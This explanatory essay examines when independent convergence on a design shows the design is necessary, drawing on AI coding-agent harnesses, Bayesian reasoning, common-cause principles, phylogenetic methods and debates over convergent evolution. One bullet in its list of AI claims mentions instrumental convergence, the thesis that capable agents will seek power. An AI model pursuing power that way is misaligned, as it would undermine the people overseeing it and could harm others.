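# When independent convergence on a design shows that the design is necessary

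## What does a convergence argument claim?

To make a convergence argument is to infer that a design is necessary from the fact that several sources arrived at it. Biologists encounter such arguments in discussions of eyes, which evolved many times, and historians encounter them in discussions of inventions that several people made at about the same time. Engineers now apply them to software. The inference is sometimes sound, but people also make it when the agreement has a simpler cause, such as one team having read another's code.

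Rotifer's undated blog post *three teams one architecture* gives a blunt example of a convergence argument. The post promotes an open-source project for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as writing software with little supervision. It compares Claude Code from Anthropic, OpenClaw, and Hermes Agent from Nous Research, and finds the same four parts in each: a memory that lasts between sessions, a way to add tools while the program runs, a process of self-improvement, and a safety check before dangerous actions. According to the post, the teams had no shared codebase. It concludes, "The convergence tells us these four are necessary."

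*The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (Dai, 2026) gives a more careful version of the argument. Dai read the source code of three coding agents, from LangChain, Earendil and DeepSeek, and found five shared elements. Dai grants that the teams knew of one another's work and that DeepSeek's agent runs a piece of Earendil's code. Even so, Dai thinks the recurrence fits a design that comes from the problem rather than from any one team, and advises builders to treat the five elements as settled.

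### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of internal numbers, which its developer sets by training. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

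*DUCTILE* (2026) adopts the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model by itself only produces text. The code around it, called the harness (often "scaffold" in older texts), turns that text into action. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. For example, in UT Austin's lecture slides *coding agent fundamentals*, Claude Code is the harness and Claude Fable 5 is the model.

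In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a small coding agent whose central loop is only 18 lines long. On each pass, the harness sends the model the standing instructions, the task and a record of earlier steps, because the model retains nothing between calls. The model replies with a request, such as to read a file or run the tests. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and repeats the process until the model signals that the task is finished or the loop reaches its limit.

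Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train their own models at or near the highest capability of the day. There are few of them, and the wider field is also small. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) puts the number of independent AI lineages at about 20 major research groups, compared with millions of species in biology. There are therefore few possible cases of repeated, separate discovery in AI.

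### The missing premise

Written out, Rotifer's inference has this shape:

Premise 1: Several teams each built a system for the same kind of task.

Premise 2: The systems share a design, D.

Conclusion: Any system for that kind of task needs D.

The conclusion does not follow from these two premises. It needs another, which people who argue this way seldom state:

Missing premise: Nothing except the necessity of D would explain the agreement well.

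Philosophers have studied the same gap in arguments from testimony. *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* (Hudson, 2026) describes a convergence argument as one that concludes a claim is probably true because a series of procedures all yield it. In one of Hudson's cases, adapted from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, ten witnesses agree on the licence plate of a cab. If the plate has six characters and each can be any of 26 letters or ten digits, about 2.2 billion plates are possible, so the witnesses did not agree by lucky guessing. Presumably they all saw the plate. Hudson then supposes that the driver can display false characters on the plate. The witnesses still agree, because they have similar eyesight and see the same false display, but they are all wrong.

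Hudson concludes that agreement alone has no special force and that support for a claim comes from the reliability of each procedure. McGinn, in *Convergence, Truth, and History*, gives agreement more weight than Hudson does, provided the investigators are independent, because their agreement would be a coincidence if the claim were false. When investigators are in contact, McGinn adds, influence can easily explain their agreement. How much an agreement should raise confidence in a claim depends on how likely the agreement would have been if the claim were false.

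A witness who correctly reads a cab's licence plate rules out every other number, because a cab has only one, but a task may have many good designs. If ten teams all arrive at design D, they have shown that D works and that people can find it, but their success is no evidence that the alternatives fail. To show that D is necessary, someone has to try the alternatives or give a reason why they could not work.

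Rotifer's post does offer reasons of that kind. It lists what goes wrong when each part is missing. For example, an agent without lasting memory forgets everything between sessions and repeats its mistakes. That may be a good argument, but the convergence adds nothing to it, because the argument would be just as good if only one team had ever built an agent.

### Four meanings of "necessary"

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett treats necessity in design as conditional, meaning that one must do a particular thing to achieve a particular goal in particular circumstances. "Necessary" can then stand for at least four different claims, and the ways people handle numbers give an everyday example of each.

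A design is strictly necessary for a task if nothing without it can do the task at all. For example, a shopkeeper must treat two and two as four to get correct totals. Dennett would not be surprised to find beings on another planet using our arithmetic, because arithmetic is true and variations on it are not. A single working alternative refutes a claim of strict necessity, however many systems share the design.

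Practical necessity is weaker because it allows for alternatives that work but take more resources or perform worse under stated conditions. People kept accounts in Roman numerals for centuries, but long multiplication is much harder with them. The claim has to include the conditions, because Roman numerals have no such disadvantage on a clock face. A working alternative doesn't refute a claim of practical necessity by itself. Someone has to measure how many more resources it takes or how much worse it performs.

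A design can also be merely the easiest one to reach. We probably count in tens because we have ten fingers, but the Maya, as Dennett notes, used base 20. Two peoples who never met could both settle on ten because they counted on their fingers. Independent agreement on a design therefore doesn't by itself show that the design is necessary.

Finally, a design may be necessary only because surrounding tools and standards already assume it. Dennett points out that the symbol "§" would serve as well as "5" for the number after four. But a shop that printed "§" on its price tags would confuse its customers, who learned "5" at school. The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example, but it is less clear than the digits because the reasons for its survival are disputed. American Scientist's *Keyboards, Codes and the Search for Optimality* attributes its survival to history and to its being good enough,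 rather than the best possible layout. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, argue that the layout came from creative design and a deliberate business strategy, and they suggest reasons for its survival other than lock-in.

This last kind of necessity is common in software. Vaughan (2026), in *The Great Convergence*, describes two conventions that many coding agents now support: AGENTS.md, a file in which a project keeps its instructions for agents, and MCP, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. An agent that supported neither could still edit code, but it would miss the instructions and connections that people have already written. Requirements can also come from the model. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, observes that developers train models together with a particular harness, so a model may work best with some part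 of the harness because it was trained with that part.

These meanings are easy to confuse. Rotifer's post calls its four parts "necessary", then "the minimum viable architecture", then "table stakes", a term for what a product needs before customers will consider it. Evidence that customers expect a safety check doesn't show that an agent needs one to run.

A definition can also make a feature necessary, but this kind of necessity is empty. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) takes four elements that the technical literature treats as recurrent (a loop, a tool interface, management of what the model sees, and control mechanisms) and makes them necessary and sufficient for being a harness. This is a reasonable way to fix the meaning of a word. But by this definition, a program that repairs bugs by a fixed sequence of steps, with no loop, is not a harness, so it can't be a counterexample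 to the claim that harnesses need loops. The definition leaves open whether repairing bugs requires a loop.

### Rival explanations

Even a precise statement of what "necessary" means leaves the missing premise to defend. At least seven other things can produce agreement between designs:

- Common ancestry: the systems descend from one earlier system, as the agent Qwen Code does from Google's Gemini CLI, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026).
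- Shared training data: the designers relied on language models that had learned the same habits from the same text, the source to which *When Context Hurts* (2026) traces "natural convergence" in designs that models produce.
- Copying: one team took the design from another, whether by reading about it, reusing the code or hiring the people who made it.
- Common incentives: the teams answer to the same customers, tests or rules, which reward one choice whether or not the task demands it.
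- A small set of options: three teams that choose at random between two designs will all agree one time in four.
- A measuring artefact: the observer's categories are so loose, or so well fitted to the cases, that different designs count as the same.
- Selective counting: the observer counts the systems that share the design and overlooks those that lack it.

A common cause is an ancestor, dataset or rule that produces agreement on a design even though the design isn't necessary. Diffusion is the spread of a design by copying, reuse or movement of people, and it can be hard to detect afterwards. *Hidden in Plain Sight* compared the instructions that coding agents send to their models and found that 87% of OpenCode's segments matched Claude Code's in June 2025. By August 2026, at least 95% of each agent's segments appeared in no other agent. Someone who compared only the latest versions would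 have found almost no shared wording and might have concluded that the agents were designed independently.

Dai does not think diffusion hurts the argument, since the thesis requires only that the same shapes recur under a shared pressure. Adoption does give some evidence that a design is useful, because a team that adopts another's solution has usually looked at it and judged it worth having. But it is poor evidence that the design is necessary, because reusing Earendil's code saves DeepSeek's engineers work whether or not an agent could do without that part.

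Measurement artefacts are easier to miss, because they can occur without any copying. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, notes that an agent that searches a branching tree of possible repairs and one that retries until the tests pass both qualify as "tool-using, planning, reflective" under the usual labels. Rotifer's self-improvement component also groups different mechanisms under one label. In Claude Code it means refining an answer within one session, in OpenClaw it means people installing new skills by hand, and only Hermes Agent has an automatic learning loop. The post acknowledges that the three differ most on this component.

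Sometimes the method of comparison guarantees the agreement. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) draws up a common plan of five harnesses by starting from the most frequent components, then splitting, merging or renaming them until each has a counterpart in every harness. This is a sensible way to describe the harnesses together, but it means that a component's presence in all five is no evidence that harnesses need it.

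The choice of cases to compare can bias a convergence argument. Dai acknowledges survivorship bias in choosing well-known projects with available source code, which leaves out abandoned projects that may have had the same five elements. The number of separate inventions also depends on the rule for counting them. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* counts five independent inventions of attention, a mechanism by which a model weighs parts of its input against one another. The number falls to four if the inventions must come from different fields and have no authors in common.

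To decide whether necessity is the best explanation for an agreement, it helps to ask how much detail the cases share, how independent they are, and under what range of conditions the agreement holds. Witnesses who agree on all six characters of a license plate give far better evidence than witnesses who agree only that they saw a cab. On the last question, Mesh Intelligence's *What Five Coding Agents Taught Me About Building My Own*, a builder's newsletter, suggests that the shared parts of coding agents mostly reflect the weaknesses of current models, in which case better models might not need them.

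The remaining question is whether anything works without the design. One way to test this is ablation, which means removing a part from a working system to see what is lost. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) proposes using ablation to check whether each mechanism in an agent is worth including. But a system may break without a part only because it was built around that part, and a system built differently from the start might never have needed it.

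### Four claims about AI

Convergence arguments support, or seem to support, four prominent claims about AI.

- Capable agents will seek power, because agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, a thesis known as instrumental convergence.
- Separately trained models come to form the same representations, the patterns of internal numbers by which they encode their inputs, because effective prediction demands them, a view that *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) extends to brains.
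- Coding agents from different teams have the same parts because the work requires those parts.
- AI companies have adopted similar frontier safety frameworks, their published rules for testing their strongest models for severe risks and responding to the results, because safety requires those practices.

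## How much is agreement worth when the sources are connected?

A convergence argument assumes that only necessity would explain the agreement well. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, expresses this assumption numerically. The posterior odds that the design is necessary equal the prior odds, estimated before anyone looked at the teams, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the agreement if the design is necessary, divided by its probability if the design is not necessary.

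### Five teams and one design

Suppose five teams have each built a working system, and all five systems contain design D. Before looking at them, an engineer puts the odds that D is strictly necessary at 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2. If D is necessary, every team with a working system must have found it, so the agreement was certain. If D is merely good, suppose each team picks it with probability 0.5.

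Five teams that choose independently will all pick a design that is good but not necessary one time in 32. The likelihood ratio is therefore 32, the posterior odds are 8 to 1, and the probability that D is necessary rises to about 0.89.

Now suppose that four of the teams copied the first. Only one team made a choice, so the ratio is 2 and the probability rises only to 0.33. The four copies provide no evidence for or against D.

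Suppose instead that nobody copied anybody, but all five teams sell to customers who insist on D, so each team would choose it with probability 0.95 even if the task didn't require it. The chance that all five would choose D without its being necessary is then about 0.77, so the ratio is 1.3 and the probability that D is necessary is about 0.24. Together, the five teams provide less evidence than one team that was free to choose. It would take 68 teams with this incentive to match the ratio of 32. Judging what agreement is worth therefore requires estimating how likely each team was to choose D anyway, as well as establishing that the teams were independent.

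Usually nobody is sure whether the teams copied each other. If the engineer thinks the teams were probably independent, but allows a 10% chance that four copied the first, the ratio falls from 32 to 12.8. Adding more teams under the same suspicion could never raise it above 20, because there would still be a 10% chance that all the others copied the first team, whose choice had an even chance of being D.

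| What connects the five teams | Chance of agreement if D is merely good | Likelihood ratio | Probability that D is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03 | 32 | 0.89 |
| A 10% chance that four copied the first | 0.08 | 12.8 | 0.76 |
| Four copied the first | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 |
| A shared incentive to choose D | 0.77 | 1.3 | 0.24 |

These results depend on the invented figure of 0.5. If D is described loosely, for example as "some form of memory", many different choices count as agreement and the figure should be higher. At 0.8, even agreement among five independent teams raises the probability only to 0.43.

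### The effective number of cases

Most real teams are somewhere between independence and copying. They read some of the same papers and hire some of the same people. The effective number of cases is the number of fully independent cases that would carry the same evidence as a set of connected ones. For n cases with an average correlation of r between pairs, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Every case counts in full when r is 0, and all the cases together count as one when r is 1. Eleven cases with r = 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent cases. A thousand cases with the same correlation would count as slightly less than two, because the total approaches 1/r as cases are added.

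The formula comes from the statistics of averages. If n independent measurements each have variance v (a measure of their spread), their average has variance v/n. A positive correlation r between each pair of measurements raises the variance of the average to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent measurements whose average would have this same variance.

This derivation assumes that all the cases have the same variance and should get the same weight, which fails when the cases come in clusters. With ten identical copies of one program and an eleventh program written separately, the average correlation is about 0.82, so the formula gives 1.2 cases, although anyone who knew the programs' history would count two. The formula also leaves out shared incentives. Once the customers' demand for D is fixed, the five teams in the example above choose independently of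 one another, so their correlation is zero and the formula gives five full cases, even though each carries very little evidence.

The correlation is hardest to estimate when the agreement is strongest, because statisticians estimate correlation from variation. If all eleven systems contain D, there is no variation in D, and an investigator has to estimate r from something else, such as records of contact between the teams or their agreement on arbitrary details like file names. Teams that share many arbitrary details have probably copied. But a team may copy its file names and invent its own memory system, so a correlation measured on one feature may be wrong for another. Later rewriting can also remove evidence of copying, as it did with the instructions that OpenCode once shared with Claude Code. Language models present the same problem, since models from different companies often make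 the same mistakes.

### Reichenbach's common cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave a general account of such correlations in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), he held that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, they must have an earlier cause in common. He also held that the correlation disappears among cases that are alike with respect to that cause. He said that the cause "screens off" one event from the other.

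Reichenbach's example is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. Suppose their food is bad one time in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill 17% of the time. Both are ill 7.3% of the time, compared with about 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. Among the occasions with bad food, both fall ill 64% of the time, which is 0.8 times 0.8, so their illnesses are uncorrelated on those occasions.

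In Reichenbach's broad sense, the demands of a task are also a common cause, since they act on every team that attempts it. His principle is therefore a reason to look for a shared influence, but it can't be used to determine whether that influence is the task, a dataset or a customer. Screening off is more useful for that. The customers explain much of the agreement if teams that serve demanding customers nearly all use D and other teams seldom do, but not if both groups use D equally often.

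Two things can be correlated without a common cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values of one go with high values of the other. Two software features that happened to spread during the same years would appear together in newer products for the same reason. Overlapping definitions can also produce a correlation, because an agent that meets a narrow definition of "planning" may automatically meet a broad definition of "reflection".

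### Related cultures and related species

Anthropologists call the problem of connected cases Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented the Anthropological Institute in London with a comparison of marriage customs among some 350 peoples, counting each people as a separate case. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the cases were independent, since several peoples might have inherited or borrowed a custom from the same source.

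Biologists face a version of this problem because related species inherit traits from the same ancestors. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) imagined testing whether brain size and body size are related, with data on eight species that form four pairs of close relatives. A standard test treats these as eight separate points. But the two species in each pair resemble each other because they were a single species until recently, so the data contain little more than four independent points. In a more extreme example, 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. The standard test finds a significant relationship between the traits, although neither group shows one on its own. The whole effect comes from the difference between the two groups, which act like two points, and a straight line can always join two points. Felsenstein put the number of independent points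 nearer to 3 than to 40.

Felsenstein's correction compares changes instead of species. The difference in brain size between two sister species depends only on what happened after they separated. Felsenstein scales each difference by the amount of change expected over that time. He then replaces the pair with an estimate of their common ancestor, compares that ancestor with its own nearest relative, and so on down the tree. Eight species yield seven independent differences in each trait. The biologist can then test whether changes in brain size go with changes in body size.

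The method requires a family tree with the length of every branch, and it assumes that traits change by Brownian motion, in many small random steps that go up as often as down. Felsenstein admitted that biologists would rarely know the tree in enough detail. *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology* (Huey, Garland and Turelli, 2019) reports that the journal's reviewers had the same doubt, but that molecular data later supplied many of the missing trees. Software has only partial records of this kind. A version history may show when one program split from another, but it won't show what an engineer remembered from a previous job.

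A convergence argument should count separate origins instead of systems. If one team invents D and nine others build on its code, D has one origin. But reconstructing origins can also undercount them. When two sister species gain a trait separately, a simple reconstruction will assign a single gain to their common ancestor. An investigator who always attributes agreement between relatives to ancestry will miss some real convergence.

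Correcting for ancestry also doesn't remove the effects of shared pressures. Felsenstein noted that the same weather or predators may push separate lineages in the same direction, as the customers pushed the five teams.

Studying one species without comparing it to others can be misleading. Huey and colleagues recount that early researchers took several physiological capacities of the Galápagos marine iguana for adaptations to diving. Biologists later found many of the same capacities in related lizards that don't dive. The equivalent check for D is to look at systems that don't perform the task. If they also have D, the task is probably not the reason for it.

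### The debate over robustness analysis

Scientists often have to draw conclusions from sources they know are connected. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the population biologist Richard Levins defended one way of doing so, now called robustness analysis. Every mathematical model of a population contains false simplifications, so Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the simplifications.

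Levins used three models to support the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. He contrasted this with the claim that populations with a higher natural growth rate end up smaller on average. Two models supported that claim, but both did so for the dubious reason that the number that makes a small population grow faster also makes an oversized one crash faster. Adding predators from outside the model can reverse the result.

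Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised the method in 1993. According to Levins's summary in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), they argued that a result that follows from every model in a set is true if at least one of the models is true, but that the models' agreement doesn't establish the result if they are all false or if nobody knows whether any of them is true. Orzack and Sober also objected that models can't be independent if they were chosen because they share an assumption. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft 2010) quotes their conclusion that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

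Levins replied that a useful model is partly true and partly false. Call the shared core C, the simplifications V1, V2 and so on, and the result R. If C together with each V implies R, and the Vs cover every admissible alternative, then C alone implies R. If the Vs cover only some of the alternatives, confidence should grow with the range they cover.

If a task led teams to design D in all possible circumstances, the task would require D. But a team's choice is weaker evidence of this than a mathematical model. A derivation shows that the result must follow from the model's assumptions, whereas a team's choice shows only that the team used D on that occasion. It might have chosen something else in the same circumstances.

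Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* drops the requirement that sources be independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of one plant's pollen jiggling in water. He wondered whether the grains' unusual shape was responsible, but found the same motion in other pollens. Powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, also moved, which ruled out a vital force found only in living matter. The experiments were nearly identical, and the result of one was a good guide to the result of the next. They were still informative because each could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. By the early twentieth century, the remaining explanation was the motion of molecules in the liquid.

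In Schupbach's account, a new case is valuable when we would expect agreement if the favoured hypothesis were true and no agreement if a particular rival were true. The case's value depends on how plausible the rival was and how well the rival fitted the earlier evidence.

The five teams can illustrate this. Suppose the engineer starts by giving probability 0.2 to D's being necessary, 0.4 to its being merely good with a shared incentive behind it, and 0.4 to its being merely good with no such incentive. After all five teams choose D, necessity stands at 0.38 and the incentive explanation at 0.59. What a sixth team's choice of D adds depends on the team:

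- If it faces the same incentive, the probability of necessity rises to 0.40.
- If it doesn't, the probability rises to 0.55.
- If its customers dislike D, so that it would adopt a merely good D only one time in twenty, the probability rises to 0.93.

Teams may copy a design that is also necessary, so copying and necessity can both explain why they agree. Schupbach treats two compatible explanations as competitors if accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain. Evidence of copying therefore removes the agreement as a reason to believe the design is necessary, but it doesn't show that the design is unnecessary.

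I find no way around one limit of this approach, which is that people can rule out only the rivals they have thought of.

 Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines further limits that arise when the sources are models instead of experiments.

### Testing a claim of necessity

The most direct test is to vary the suspected common cause. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures, which biologists named mesosomes. The structures did not appear when researchers prepared their samples in other ways, so biologists concluded that the original preparation had created them. An investigator studying software could give the same task to teams that use different language models or serve different customers. If D disappears when the suspected cause is removed, that cause explains the agreement; otherwise, the investigator can rule out one rival to the claim that D is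 necessary.

Dates and records of borrowing can reveal diffusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces British fish and chips and Japanese tempura, both battered, deep-fried seafood, to a Moorish dish of thirteenth-century Iberia, which Sephardic Jews took to Britain and Portuguese traders to Japan. A common origin doesn't always produce a resemblance. The Latin "duo" and the Armenian "erku", both meaning "two", look unrelated, but linguists connect them through a regular correspondence between "du" and "erk". Dates can rule out copying by a team only if the team settled on D before it could have learned of anyone else's version.

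Counting failures to converge is also important. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023) points out that finding a result is not robust has value. Suppose that ten teams built systems and an observer reports only five that share D. If D is merely good and each team picks it with probability 0.5, at least five of the ten will have it 62% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, although the five reported teams seem to justify 32. The count should also include abandoned projects. Those that failed because they lacked D support the claim that D is necessary, while those that had D and failed show only that D is not sufficient.

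Ablation can make a part seem more or less necessary than it is. Removing a part may break only systems designed around it. An arch bridge collapses without its keystone, for example, but bridges can be built without keystones. A twin-engine airliner can keep flying with either engine shut down, but it still needs one of them. A good ablation therefore removes parts together as well as one at a time, and lets the builders redesign the rest of the system to work without them.

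One working design without D refutes the claim that D is strictly necessary, however many sources agree on D. In the Bayesian calculation, such a counterexample has probability zero if D is strictly necessary, so it multiplies the likelihood ratio from their agreement by zero.

A reported counterexample might not be genuine, because the system might do an easier version of the task or contain D under another name. Suppose there were a 1% chance of mistakenly reporting a counterexample if D were necessary, and a 50% chance of reporting one if D were merely good. The report would still cut the probability that D is necessary, after five independent agreements, from 0.89 to 0.14. Examining the system more closely could resolve doubts about the report, but finding more teams that use D would not show whether this system works without it. If the system does work without D, then D is at most practically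 necessary.

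## What does repeated evolution show about inevitability?

Convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages evolve similar features, as birds and bats both evolved wings. Biologists disagree about whether such cases show that some results of evolution were inevitable. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould started the modern dispute with *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book built around a thought experiment in which the "tape of life" is rewound to some point in the distant past and evolution runs again. Gould thought the result would be a different living world, and doubted that anything like humans would evolve a second time.

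Gould's main example was the Cambrian, a period about 500 million years ago when most of today's major animal body plans arose, along with many odd ones that died out. He argued that a biologist observing these animals at the time could not have predicted which would survive from how specialised, complex or prominent they were. In his view, their survival was largely luck, and everything that descended from them depended on that luck.

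Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues from convergence that evolution is remarkably predictable. He reports that flight arose at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the theropods, the two-legged dinosaurs from which birds descend. He also cites a single-celled parasite that has evolved the shape of a tapeworm, including attachment structures and segments. George McGhee explains such cases by arguing that the laws of physics and geometry allow only a few ways to solve a functional problem.

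### What Gould denied

The philosophers Powell and Mariscal argue in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* (2015) that Gould's critics often attacked a claim he almost certainly did not make. McGhee, for example, set out to refute the view that evolution never repeats itself. But Gould expected a certain kind of repetition. Crustaceans have repeatedly turned their front walking legs into feeding limbs, and Gould explained this by their shared, inherited developmental system, which made the change easy. He also granted that physical laws constrain the general shapes of organisms, but he denied that the details would come out the same.

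Powell and Mariscal restate Gould's thesis as a claim about frequency. An outcome is radically contingent if it depends on events that would be unlikely to recur in the great majority of possible histories of life. Whether an outcome is contingent can depend on the point from which history is replayed. An outcome may be almost certain once complex animals exist, even if complex animals were themselves a fluke.

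We can't observe other histories of life, so convergence is the closest thing we have to repeated trials. To count against Gould's view, it has to support the claims that the same problem comes up throughout the history of life, that only a few designs solve it, and that lineages can reach those designs from very different starting points.

### Why a count of repetitions says little

The anoles, small insect-eating lizards of the genus *Anolis*, look like an ideal test. Zachary Blount, an evolutionary biologist, describes them in American Scientist (2017). On each of the large Caribbean islands, lizards that run along the ground have long legs and those that live on twigs have short ones. Lizards of each type look strikingly alike from island to island. In 1998 Jonathan Losos and his colleagues showed that a twig lizard's closest relatives are usually lizards of other types on its own island.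 The same types had therefore evolved repeatedly rather than simply spreading across the sea, and Losos's team took this as evidence against Gould.

Powell and Mariscal reject the test. The anoles lived on separate islands, but they began with very similar developmental systems, which may have made the same few body shapes easy to evolve on every island. The result is therefore good evidence of how anoles tend to evolve, but poor evidence of what would have evolved if anoles had never existed.

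They call this kind of case "Gouldian repetition": evolution repeats itself because selection acts on developmental machinery that the lineages inherited and that could easily have been different. They call all other repetition "true convergence". Biologists have identified the machinery in sticklebacks, which reduced their pelvic armour in one isolated glacial lake after another because selection deactivated the same gene each time.

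Inherited machinery is a common cause that is easy to miss. Felsenstein's correction, which counts separate changes instead of species, would not reveal it, because each island's lizards did change separately but shared a bias toward the same changes.

A trait may also have evolved many times because of a condition that happened to hold on Earth. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, and insects and spiders have come to mimic ants more than 70 times. If beetles are a radically contingent product of life on this planet, most other histories of life would lack these flowers, however often they evolved in this one. Vessels for transporting water evolved far fewer times, but Powell and Mariscal consider them much better evidence of inevitability because the physics of moving water is the same everywhere.

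Repeated evolution may not even show that a trait is useful. Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, describes several other ways lineages come to resemble each other. One is chance, since simulated lineages that change only at random can converge quite often. Chance agreement is even more likely when there are few options, as at a single position in DNA, which can hold only one of four letters.

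A trait can also be a by-product. Many salamanders have four toes on a foot instead of five. The number of toes depends partly on the number of cells in the developing limb, which is lower in salamanders with small bodies or large cells. Selection may have favoured small salamanders without favouring four toes.

Even a trait that suits its environment may not have evolved as an adaptation to it. The flat head of the lizard *Anolis bartschi* suits life on rocks, but the species inherited it from ancestors that lived in trees. Losos therefore recommends checking what a trait does. Some web-footed salamanders can cling to smooth, wet surfaces, but many cannot, so clinging is unlikely to explain every case of webbed feet.

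Losos also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that if lineages all changed the same gene, they had no alternative. The result may still be the best of several possible ones. To find out, biologists have to produce the alternatives by selective breeding or genetic manipulation and measure how well they perform.

### Specificity, independence and scope

Powell and Mariscal propose three measures to use instead of a count of cases. Specificity is how much detail the cases share, so "blubber" is more specific than "insulation". Independence is the degree to which the lineages reached the trait without shared developmental causes. Scope is how common the conditions are under which the trait evolves.

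Evidence that evolution repeatedly produces a general shape does not show that it would also repeat the details, as one of McGhee's predictions illustrates. He is confident that any large, fast swimmers in the ocean of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, would have streamlined bodies and look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. The evidence that they would be streamlined is good, because both squid and many vertebrates have that shape and water resists movement everywhere, but Gould would have agreed with that much. McGhee contradicts Gould only if he means that the swimmers would have a dolphin's other features too. His examples all come from vertebrates, which share an inherited body plan, and squid look very little like dolphins apart from their streamlining and their eyes.

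Independence is harder to judge. The distance between lineages on the tree of life is a rough guide, so a few repetitions across the major divisions of the animal kingdom are usually stronger evidence than dozens within one family. For example, insects evolved a drum-like ear more than 20 times, and vertebrates evolved a similar structure through very different developmental mechanisms. But some very distant lineages still use the same ancient genes, so distance can make them seem more independent than they are. A more direct test is to disable a shared gene and see whether the trait changes.

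A trait can evolve only where all the conditions it depends on are met, so the rarest condition limits how widely it can occur. A streamlined body needs a fluid to move through and enough internal structure to hold its shape. A dolphin's body also needs the vertebrate body plan, which might never evolve in other histories of life.

| Repeated trait | Specificity | Independence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
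| Body types of anoles | High | Low: very similar developmental systems | Narrow: requires anoles |
| Beetle-pollinated flowers | High | Probably low: all are flowering plants | Narrow: requires beetles |
| Streamlined swimmers | Low | High: squid as well as vertebrates | Wide: requires a fluid and a sturdy body |
| Dolphin-like swimmers | High | Low: vertebrates only | Narrow: requires the vertebrate body plan |
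| Image-forming eyes | High | Fairly high, but open to dispute | Wide: requires light |

The best evidence against Gould comes from detailed traits that recur in distant lineages under common conditions.

### The eye as a test case

Camera eyes, in which one lens focuses light onto a retina, evolved separately in vertebrates, molluscs, arthropods and the group that includes jellyfish. Some single-celled organisms also have a version. Compound eyes, which are made of many small units, also evolved several times. Light is almost everywhere, and the laws of optics leave few ways to make an image from it.

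Two discoveries cast doubt on the independence of these origins. First, a gene called Pax-6 sets off eye development in animals as different as vertebrates and arthropods. Second, the two types of light-sensitive cell in animal eyes were probably already present in the common ancestor of all bilaterians, the large group of animals with a left and a right side. On some accounts, both types descend from a single kind of cell that arose once, in early bacteria. Gould concluded from Pax-6 that eyes had not evolved independently.

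Powell and Mariscal disagree. The common ancestor probably had Pax-6 and the light-sensitive cells but no complex eye, so the arrangement of lens and retina still evolved separately. Genetic experiments also indicate that Pax-6 triggers eye development without determining the features that make two eyes alike. On this view, shared history undermines independence only for the features it helped produce.

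The light-sensitive cells are a more serious problem, because an eye can't work without something like them. Powell and Mariscal reply that a single origin doesn't prove that the cells were an accident. The pigment rhodopsin can start a nerve signal in response to a single photon, so it may be the best solution to a very constrained problem. They leave open whether light-sensing would evolve again, and conclude only that complex eyes are a robust result of evolution once light-sensitive cells exist.

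About 70 lineages have eyespots, simple patches that detect light, but the vast majority of them never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. Powell and Mariscal argue that this does not support Gould's claim that many important outcomes would not recur at all, even in thousands of histories. An outcome can be unlikely in any one lineage and still be nearly certain to occur in at least one of them. If each of 70 lineages had a 5% chance of evolving a lens, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did.

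That answer works against Gould, but it doesn't show that the lens is necessary. In the same example, 95% of lineages would get by without one. A camera eye isn't the only option even for forming images, since compound eyes also form them and some animals build up a picture of their surroundings from echoes. The repeated evolution of the camera eye is therefore good evidence that one is likely to evolve somewhere in a whole history of life, but much weaker evidence that any particular lineage needs one.

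### Replaying evolution in the laboratory

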